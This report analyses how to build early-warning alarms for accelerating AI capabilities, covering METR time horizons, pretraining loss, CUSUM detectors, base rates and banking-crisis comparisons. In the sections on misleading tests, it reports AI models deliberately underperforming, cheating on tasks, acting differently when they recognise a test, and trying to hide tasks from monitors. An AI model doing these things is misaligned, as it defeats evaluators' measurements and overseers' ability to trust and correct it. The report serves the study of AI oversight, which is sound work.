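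METR's tasks are now too easy to measure recent models reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few tasks are long enough to challenge such a model. When METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, only 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

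The growth rate of AI time horizons is easier to establish than their level. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's fitted doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis treating the times humans take on the tasks as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals about five months of growth at the fitted rate. An alarm for faster growth is therefore more reliable than an alarm for reaching a particular horizon, such as 40 hours.

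Even the measured pace of progress depends on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A baseline fitted partly to progress in the 2-to-30-minute range may be too steep, and could make a real acceleration today look normal.

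Models also do much worse on ordinary work than on METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from index scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published for their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for the leading model on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. For matched models, the ratios were still 33 and 41. Some of the gap may exist because some internal tasks were impossible, as Naam discusses.

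Naam concludes that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do. That is a good reason to doubt forecasts of automated research based on those charts. It is a weaker reason to worry less about cyberattacks, because an attacker's program can check automatically whether it got in, much as METR's automatic scoring checks whether a model completed a task.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new round of METR tests in November. The tests included much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement.

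### What pretraining loss adds

OpenAI's Pachocki argues for using loss as a shared measure because it summarizes broad ability in one number, takes longer to hit a ceiling than ordinary tests, and can reveal new abilities before anyone has tested for them. He also values being able to measure it before reinforcement learning, during which he expects some of the risk to arise.

Kaplan's first objection to using loss as a limit is that it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. The table gives the figures 凤凰网 took from his post, with Epoch AI's public scores as a check.

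| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |

The three Claude models had the same loss to three decimal places, yet the last scored over ten points more than the first. OpenAI's pair is stronger evidence against using loss as an indicator, because GPT-4.5 had lower loss than o3 but was clearly the weaker model. An alarm based on loss could have gone off for GPT-4.5 but not for o3. Epoch AI's scores show the same pattern, so the objection doesn't depend on Anthropic's private tests.

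Different companies' model losses can't be compared. The latest figures are 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but each company measured loss on its own text. Mowshowitz notes that loss also depends on the tokenizer, the rules a model uses to cut text into pieces.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost. Towards the end of pretraining, developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model, which lowers the loss. Changing that schedule, or training the model partly for something other than predicting the next piece of text, could raise the loss without weakening the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss. A company that wanted to lower its capability index, by contrast, would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

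*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an extreme example of how a developer could game such a limit. A model could be very capable without ever producing the letter Z. But it would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, and since the loss averages −ln *p*, one such text would make the loss infinite. This trick would be obvious, but subtler ones might go unnoticed. Larsen and colleagues therefore want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and to retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities that its developer may have hidden. They admit that it may be unclear what counts as gaming, for example when a company adopts a new training objective for good reasons.

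The third objection concerns Pachocki's proposal to cap loss. Kaplan expects a cap to push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. He cites automated audits of four Claude models that went through the same later training. From the smallest model to the largest, they scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, where a lower score means less misbehaviour. He acknowledges that this evidence is thin. The largest model, Fable 5.2, was also the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit.

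The objection about gaming is weaker while loss is used only to inform analysts, because companies have little reason to distort it until an alert can delay a product. In either case, loss still misses capability gains from reinforcement learning. A sudden fall in loss deserves attention, as OpenAI's did in 2026, but a flat loss is no evidence that capability has stopped growing. Kaplan himself would keep loss as an early-warning tool alongside an index and other tests.

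### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI makes its own development faster, every other indicator may soon leave its baseline. Evaluators therefore try to measure the speed-up itself, but test scores are a poor guide to it. Suppose that researchers spend 40% of their time writing code and 60% on everything else, including waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the whole project becomes only

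$$\frac{1}{0.6+0.4/10} \approx 1.6$$

times as fast. A model could improve enormously at coding tests and change the pace of research much less.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at the company, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had access for ten business days and ran five tasks, including a limited-budget version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

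Its November update added tasks that require more judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. An alarm set to trigger only when models produced useful evaluations would have missed that improvement.

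Evidence from inside a company gives a more accurate estimate of the real speed-up. The main example is METR's study of Anthropic, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A faster pace can come from better AI, more chips or a good idea, and these causes are hard to separate until well afterward.

### An alarm that trips before the danger

Developers test at intervals and need time to respond, so an alarm has to sound well before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose that a measured ability doubles every three months, the developer tests it quarterly and a response takes two months. In the worst case, the ability passes the alarm level the day after a test. The developer finds out three months later and finishes responding two months after that. In those five months the ability grows by a factor of

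$$2^{(3+2)/3} = 2^{5/3} \approx 3.2$$

The alarm must therefore sit at about a third of the dangerous level. If a 40-hour horizon were dangerous, it would have to go off at 12.6 hours. Different assumptions move it a long way:

| Doubling time | Test interval | Response time | Alarm level, as share of dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 2 months | 50% |
| 4 months | 3 months | 2 months | 42% |
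| 3 months | 3 months | 2 months | 31% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 2 months | 16% |
| 2 months | 3 months | 2 months | 18% |

Testing monthly instead of quarterly lets the developer set the alarm much closer to the danger level, which should mean fewer false alarms. But the evaluation takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, and two extra weeks would lower the 31% to 28%. The bottom row shows the calculation's greatest weakness. If progress speeds up, which is what the system should detect, a margin that was safe when the developer chose it becomes too small.

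On an index such as the ECI, steady progress adds points instead of multiplying the score. At 14 points a year, five months of progress is about six points, so the alarm would be set about six points below the dangerous score.

Developers began to write such margins into their safety frameworks in 2023, often using effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, set a sixfold margin and required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. If effective compute grew fourfold between tests, only a further 1.5-fold increase remained within the margin for the response. At a growth rate of tenfold a year, that would last about two months.

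OpenAI's first framework, three months later, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, but gave no numerical margin. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It later described "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold that it could adjust if its margin became too small for the pace of progress. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 dropped the twofold rule. Flexible wording lets a company adjust its testing when progress speeds up, but outsiders can no longer calculate whether the margin is large enough.

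The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025, sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable danger. A model past the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. The developer should suspend development or deployment of a model past the red line. In the laboratory's first assessment, no model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. However, most models had already crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the one for biological and chemical risks. The laboratory would need further thresholds between yellow and red, because a yellow line that most models have crossed no longer provides early warning about the next model.

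### Why test results mislead

A margin is only as good as the test behind it, and tests can put a model's ability too low or too high.

The most common reason for a low result is weak elicitation, where testers get less out of the model than it can do because they give it poor tools, poor instructions or too little time. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, from February 2025, forecast that by the start of 2026 agents would score 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Whether an alarm set between those figures went off would have depended as much on the tester's skill as on the model. METR reduces the problem by adapting its tools to each model on a small set of practice tasks, then checking that the model had enough room to finish.

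A test can also become too easy to register further gains. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. Even a very large jump in capability beyond GPT-4.1 would add only about three points. METR has trouble measuring above 16 hours for the same reason.

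Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test, as Fable 5.2 may have done in Anthropic's audits. Some have underperformed on purpose. In experiments that Apollo Research published in December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 99% to 34% when it read a document saying that a high score would lead its developer to remove that ability. Apollo had designed the situation to encourage underperformance, so the result shows that deliberate underperformance is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

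Reading a model's written reasoning can expose such behaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes related experiments in which models trying to hide a task from an automated monitor nearly always stated their plan in their reasoning. This safeguard may be weakening. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is somewhat less legible, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when told to.

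Leaked test questions push scores up. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original solutions from memory. METR keeps its tasks private and uses only providers that do not retain the data. Cheating during a test also raises scores. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs initially scored as successes on METR's tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Removing these runs shortens the measured horizon, but it delays the result because people have to check the suspicious runs.

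Test scores can be too low or too high, so testers can't correct them with a single adjustment. A low score is poor evidence of safety if testers didn't draw out the model's full abilities or if the model detected that it was being tested. A high score is more informative once testers have ruled out leaks and cheating, because the model must have been able to do the work.

### The models that outsiders cannot test

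Public indicators mostly describe released models, but companies often keep their strongest models internal for months. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three unreleased models had scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November on its index. The September model was already ahead of Fable 5.2, which scored 179.4. Outsiders who followed only released models underestimated the company's best model for more than two months, and by November the gap was 6.9 points. Anthropic similarly had no index score for OpenAI's newest internal model.

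Outsiders also don't know how companies use unreleased models, which can already speed up research or break into systems. METR normally publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, and even released models can go unmeasured. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those for which it had no time horizon.

Publishing internal scores regularly would remove much of this delay, and would be most useful if companies used the same tests and settings. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of text for measuring loss. Until then, Mowshowitz suggests tracking one company's models over time, which is enough to spot a break in its trend. METR staff have contributed to STREAM, a standard for what companies should disclose about their dangerous-capability tests. It has so far concentrated on chemical and biological weapons. But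 even when companies publish their results, outsiders still depend on their choices about what to test and how much effort to put into testing.

Embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, would address that problem. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting them. They could test a model soon after training, try stronger elicitation and compare its scores with what it does in daily use. For early warning, their contracts matter as much as their access, because an evaluator who found a dangerous jump would need the right to report it outside the company without waiting for company review. Anthropic, for example, could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Opus 5.5 before publication.

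## Setting the level at which an alarm sounds

An evaluator with the right to report a dangerous jump in capability still needs a rule for recognising one. Capability scores rise with most new models and scatter around their trend, so analysts have to decide beforehand how far above the trend a single score must be, or how many scores in a row must be slightly above it, to justify an alert.

### Adding up small surprises

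Analysts start with a baseline forecast for each reading. They subtract the forecast from the observed value and divide by σ, the standard deviation of their past forecast errors. The result is the residual:

$$r_t = \frac{\text{observed}_t - \text{forecast}_t}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the baseline predicts a best index score of 170 this month, σ is 2 points, and the best model scores 173. The residual is 1.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, chance alone produces a residual that high about once in 15 readings, so this one is weak evidence of a shift.

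A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, looks for several such readings close together. It keeps a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + r_t - 0.5)$$

The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds 4. Here are six readings in a row:

| Reading | Residual | Sum before any reset | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
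| 6 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 (alarm) |

No single reading was remarkable, but four high ones in a row are hard to attribute to chance. Subtracting 0.5 each time pulls the total back down when nothing is happening. Resetting the total to zero stops a run of low readings from pushing it so far below zero that a later rise would be hidden. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best amount to subtract is half the shift one wants to detect, so 0.5 suits a lasting shift of one standard deviation.

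The alarm level sets the balance between false alarms and delay. SAS Institute's software manual gives the averages in *XCHART Statement* (1999):

| Alarm level | Readings between false alarms | Readings to catch a shift of 1σ | Readings to catch a shift of 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

Raising the alarm level by one point adds about two readings of delay after a shift of 1σ, but makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Lorden proved that CUSUM gives close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are rare, but it still has to trade delay against false alarms. In an example in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), the data change at the 500th observation and the alarm sounds 60 observations later. A more sensitive setting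 would have raised a false alarm at the 112th.

A simpler rule raises an alert whenever a single reading exceeds 2.75σ. It has about the same false-alarm rate as a CUSUM with a level of 4, but needs 25 readings on average to catch a shift of 1σ, compared with 8.4 for the CUSUM. The simple rule is slightly faster for a shift of 3σ, at 1.7 readings against 2.2, so it makes sense to run both.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how the two rules detect different things. It scored well above Anthropic's trend, but the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not. Anthropic put Opus 4.7 only about one point above a line fitted to eight earlier models, in a statement quoted in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two* on LessWrong. A CUSUM would have risen and then fallen back, correctly indicating no lasting change in pace. But one exceptional model can be dangerous even if the next is ordinary,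 and only the single-reading rule would detect it.

The averages in the table hold only if every reading brings new information and the baseline is right, and neither is safe to assume for AI. Epoch AI counted only 17 record-setting models in the four years to December 2025, about one every three months, so a weekly reading of the top score would mostly repeat the previous week's. If the baseline is too low by a quarter of a standard deviation, false alarms at level 4 come every 77 readings instead of every 335. Analysts also have to freeze the baseline while they watch, because refitting it after every release bends the line towards the new data and hides the acceleration they are looking for.

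### When the pace changes

If progress speeds up, the gap between the scores and the baseline widens every month. Suppose the index had been rising by 14 points a year and now rises by 28, with σ still at 2 points. Without noise, the residuals in successive months are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.3 and 2.9, and the CUSUM passes 4 in the fifth month.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested an alarm for this situation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted a line with one bend to the scores of the leading models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was at least twice the slope before it. They then ran the alarm on artificial data. When every model doubled its pace and noise was moderate, the alarm went off within two to three months. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising noise from half the moderate level to four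 times that level made detection 4.1 times slower on average.

On artificial data with no acceleration, the alarm went off 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the alarm to pick out cases for further investigation, and suggest that other methods from sequential testing, the field CUSUM comes from, might do better.

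Their result on real data depended on the exact alarm level. The fitted line bent in April 2024, and progress afterwards was 1.95 times as fast as before, just under the alarm level of 2. An analyst who had chosen 1.9 would have reported an acceleration from the same data. The speed-up in Epoch AI's later analysis has a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1 times, so the true figure could be on either side of 2.

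### How often an alert is right

Even a good alarm is often wrong when the danger is rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance each quarter that a company's AI programme undergoes a dangerous shift. The alarm detects 90% of these shifts and also goes off in 5% of the quarters without one. In 1,000 quarters there will be 20 dangerous shifts, of which the alarm catches 18. It will also go off in 49 of the 980 safe quarters. Of its 67 alerts, 18 are right:

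$$P(\text{danger}\mid\text{alert}) = \frac{0.02\times0.9}{0.02\times0.9+0.98\times0.05} \approx 27\%$$

The share of alarms that are correct is easy to confuse with the 90% detection rate. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann (2018) warn about the same mistake in finance in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*. If two-thirds of crises came after a warning, that doesn't mean two-thirds of warnings precede a crisis.

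False alarms add up when someone watches the whole industry. Twenty programmes observed for a year give 80 programme-quarters, with about four false alarms and between one and two true ones. A coordinator would receive an alert roughly every ten weeks, and about three-quarters of the alerts would be false. Watching more indicators also produces more false alarms if any one of them can trigger an alert. With ten independent indicators, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe quarter is 40%.

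### A second signal

Analysts can rule out most false alerts by waiting for a second, independent signal of the same quality. It would confirm about 16 of the 18 true alerts but only two or three of the 49 false ones, so the chance that the danger is real rises to about 87% when both signals agree. However, requiring both signals also raises the share of dangerous shifts missed from 10% to 19%.

The calculation assumes that the two signals err independently. If leaked test questions inflate a model's score on one index, a second index that uses many of the same tests will probably be wrong for the same reason. If the second signal goes off in half of the first signal's 49 false alarms, it confirms about 25 of them, and the chance of real danger rises only from 27% to about 40%.

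Agreement alone doesn't show whether signals share their errors. Ho and colleagues could predict METR's time horizons from their own capability scores with an R² of 0.85, so the scores accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons. The two measures could agree this closely because both track capability well, or because the same practice distorts both, such as companies training their models heavily on tasks that a computer can mark.

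Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: its index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. All three focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, a test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The agreement among the first three is therefore good evidence of faster progress in work that computers can check, but weaker evidence that AI was improving faster at everything. Analysts who want a more independent second signal could look at how a company divides its compute or at incidents in real use.

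A second signal can improve an alarm only slightly when it is related to the first. Aldasoro and colleagues measure alarms for banking crises by their noise-to-signal ratio, the false-alarm rate divided by the share of crises caught. Requiring a property boom as well as heavy borrowing lowered this ratio from 25.7% to 20.9% for one measure of credit and from 22.4% to 11.8% for a measure of the cost of servicing debt. In the AI example, a fully independent second signal would cut the ratio from about 5.6% to 0.3%. House prices and borrowing tend to rise in the same booms, so combining them helps less.

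### When an alert justifies acting

Whether an alert that is right 27% of the time deserves a response depends on what the response costs. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *C* the cost of a measure that turns out to be a mistake, and *L* the loss that the measure averts if it is correct, after subtracting its own cost. Acting has a chance *p* of gaining *L* and a chance 1 − *p* of losing *C*, so it is worthwhile when

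$$pL > (1-p)C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{C}{L} < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At 27%, the right-hand side is 18/49, or about 0.37. If a six-week delay would avert a loss of $1 billion, the developer should accept a mistaken delay that costs up to about $370 million. After two independent alerts, the limit rises to 6.6, so a measure that costs several times the loss it might avert is worth taking.

The same rule shows which measures need an alarm. Before any alert, the chance of danger is 2% and the limit is about 0.02. Measures below that limit, perhaps including tighter control over who can copy a model, are worth keeping in place all the time. Weather forecasters use a slightly different version, in which people pay for protection whether or not the storm comes. The Australian weather research body CAWCR notes that a forecast is most valuable when the ratio of cost to loss equals the base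 rate. If the ratio is far below the base rate, people should protect themselves regardless of the forecast, and if it is far above, even a good forecast may not justify the expense.

Each measure should therefore have its own alarm level, low for minor measures and high for disruptive ones. With a CUSUM, analysts might rerun a suspicious test when the total passes 2, which happens by chance about every 39 readings. They might recommend a pause in training only when the total passes 6, which happens by chance about every 2,553 readings. After a lasting shift of 1σ, the higher alarm sounds about eight readings later than the lower one, so the minor measures have to suffice until then.

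The rule is hardest to use for catastrophes. If *L* includes a small chance of millions of deaths, the rule justifies almost any measure, and the result depends mainly on a guess about *L*. The measure's effectiveness also matters. A release delay that prevents the harm only half the time has half the expected benefit, so it justifies about half the cost.

### What an unknown base rate changes

Nobody knows how often dangerous shifts in AI occur or what share of them an alarm would catch, so the 2% base rate and 90% detection rate are only illustrations. The table shows what happens if the true base rate is ten times lower or higher and the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

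| | Base rate 0.2% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alert is right | 3.5% | 27% | 82% |
| Two independent alerts are right | 39% | 87% | 99% |
| Highest *C*/*L* worth accepting after one alert | 0.036 | 0.37 | 4.5 |
| False alarms a year, 20 programmes | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| True alerts a year, 20 programmes | 0.14 | 1.4 | 14 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes with the base rate, so a coordinator who doesn't know that rate can still plan staff and procedures for about four a year. An alert also multiplies the odds of danger by 18 in every column, and a second independent signal multiplies them by 18 again. Drastic measures still need stronger evidence than minor ones.

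The exact limits no longer hold. Taking a measure with a *C*/*L* of 0.2 after one alert is worthwhile at the middle rate, but not at the low one. We also can't claim that most alerts will be false, because at a base rate of 20% most would be true. Experience might rule out the highest rate fairly soon, since it implies 16 dangerous shifts a year among 20 programmes, and people would probably notice some of them even without an alarm.

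The chance that a single alert is right also depends on the alarm's accuracy. It would fall from 27% to about 16% if the alarm either caught only 45% of dangerous shifts or went off in 10% of safe quarters. The 38% that Ho and colleagues found depends on how long the alarm has been running, so it is not a quarterly rate. If an alarm did go off in 38% of safe quarters, fewer than 5% of its alerts would be right.

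### Testing alarms on past banking crises

Economists have a longer record against which to test their alarms. Their best-known banking alarm, the credit-to-GDP gap, is the difference between a country's ratio of private debt to national output and its long-run trend. A large gap means borrowing has outgrown the economy for some time. Regulators use the gap to help decide when banks must hold extra capital.

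Aldasoro and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), tested the gap on 42 countries and territories, with data often starting in 1980. They calculated the trend at each date only from earlier data, so the test used only information that policymakers had at the time. They counted an alert as correct if a crisis followed within three years.

An alarm set at 9 percentage points caught 80% of 30 crises. Its noise-to-signal ratio of 25.7% implies that it was also on for about 21% of the quiet periods. In a smaller sample of 19 crises, chosen to compare several indicators on the same data, it caught 78.9% and the ratio worsened to 32.6%. As a rule of thumb, about half of the breaches of an alarm level in the BIS data led to a crisis.

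By this measure, the credit gap multiplies the odds of a crisis by roughly four, compared with 18 for the hypothetical AI alarm. At a base rate of 2%, an alert as informative as the credit gap would be right only about 7% of the time. The 90% and 5% in the AI example are therefore generous compared with the performance of one of the most closely studied alarms in economics.

The economists didn't know how policymakers weighed a missed crisis against a false alarm, so they could not set the level by comparing the harm of each. They instead chose the level with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among those that caught at least two-thirds of crises. BIS Quarterly Review's *Evaluating EWIs* (2018) shows the choice for the United Kingdom, where a level of 9 gave warning of both the 1991 and 2007 crises. A higher level would have reduced false alarms, but any level above 11.5 would have missed the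 2007 crisis. The BIS also publishes a lower, amber level of 4, which catches at least 90% of crises but gives more false alarms, so it would suit inexpensive precautions.

Some of the alarms counted as false were only early. The gap often signals a crisis five to seven years ahead, which is outside the three-year limit, although the borrowing it detects is real. An AI alarm needs a similar limit, fixed in advance, because otherwise its defenders can always say that the danger is still coming.

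The 80% detection rate is based on only 30 crises, so it could easily be 14 percentage points too high or too low. The true uncertainty is larger because crises are not independent. Of the 19 in the smaller sample, 12 were part of the global financial crisis that began in 2007. Central banks still test and adjust the method. *Credit gap as real-time early warning indicator of financial imbalances* (2025), a South African Reserve Bank briefing, compared several ways to calculate the trend and found the established one reliable for South Africa.

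### The same test on AI

A rough version of this test can be run on Epoch AI's published scores. It uses the best score at the end of each quarter from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The baseline rises at the earlier growth rate of 8.3 points a year, σ is assumed to be 2 points, and the CUSUM has an alarm level of 4. The baseline also needs a starting point, so the table compares a line that starts at GPT-4's score in March 2023 with one that starts at Gemini 1.5 Pro's in May 2024.

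| End of | Best score | *S*, line from GPT-4 | *S*, line from Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 136.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| December 2024 | 142.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| March 2025 | 142.3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| June 2025 | 148.8 | 1.4 | 6.1 (alarm) |
| September 2025 | 150.0 | 2.4 | – |
| December 2025 | 154.0 | 4.3 (alarm) | – |

Both alarms detected the acceleration, one more than nine months after the first reasoning models and the other more than 15 months after. They differ only in where the baseline starts. GPT-4's score is a particularly weak starting point because its margin of error runs from 114.6 to 132.7. A fitted line would be a better baseline than either, but it would also depend on a handful of early models with uncertain scores. Monthly readings or a lower alarm level might have given an earlier warning, at the risk of more false alarms.

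Even this test benefits from hindsight. Epoch AI calculated the 8.3-point growth rate after finding the bend, and an analyst in 2024 wouldn't have known where to stop fitting the old trend. Epoch AI also recalculates every model's score as test results come in, so the scores used here are later estimates. A fair test would use the scores as they stood on each date.

Epoch AI's 2026 study avoided part of this problem by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and scoring each on later data, then repeating the process with one more observation each time. The best predictor on the three accelerating measures was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with progress about two to three times as fast for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the results don't establish a growth rate. Hindsight still influenced the choice of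 curves, because nobody would have drawn a separate line for reasoning models before they existed.

The larger obstacle is that AI has had few shifts on which to test an alarm. If an alarm catches the only known acceleration, its true detection rate could still be as low as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Catching three out of three would raise that lower bound to only 37%. Analysts may also try many alarm levels and baselines until a combination fits the past data, which makes even a perfect record unconvincing.

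Analysts could publish the baseline, alarm level and time limit now and record every alert from then on. Twenty programmes would supply 80 quarterly results a year, enough to roughly estimate the false-alarm rate within a year or two. Estimating the detection rate would take much longer. If dangerous shifts occurred in 2% of those quarterly results, there would be only one or two a year, and analysts would have to learn about any shifts the alarm missed.

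## The 2026 acceleration at OpenAI and Anthropic, and how to read it

In November 2026, outside analysts reported that Anthropic's capability scores had been rising about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about seven times as fast since February 2026. People who have studied the figures closely still disagree about what caused either change.

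### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that METR did not try those models. METR took no payment. Anthropic could decline METR's requests, and midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

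Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

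That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations for the difference. The 1.4 may understate Anthropic's progress because Anthropic's models are less tuned to tests than its competitors' models, or Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

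Including unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. It also made it much harder to argue that Anthropic's scores took a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept their old pace, which Mowshowitz says one could argue from the public models alone. METR could place the internal models on the timeline because it knew when each had become available to most employees.

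METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. On a simple reading, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. But METR had no decisive evidence on AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

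The redactions limit what readers can check most on this question. Anthropic removed METR's key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress, and its details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can check some of the evidence that progress sped up, but very little of the evidence about why.

### Thirteen loss figures

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, each measured after pretraining on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend:

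$$L(t)=\begin{cases}L_b+0.022\,(\tau-t) & t\le\tau\\ L_b-0.156\,(t-\tau) & t>\tau\end{cases}$$

Here *t* is time in years, *τ* is the date of the bend (February 2026) and *L*ᵦ is the loss at the bend. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

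The fit estimates four quantities (two slopes, a date and a level) from at most 13 points, and it leaves out one internal OpenAI model. If the 13 models were spread evenly over four years, two or three would fall in the nine months after the bend, and about five would if releases were twice as frequent in that period. Some of those may share a pretraining run, in which case they amount to a single measurement.

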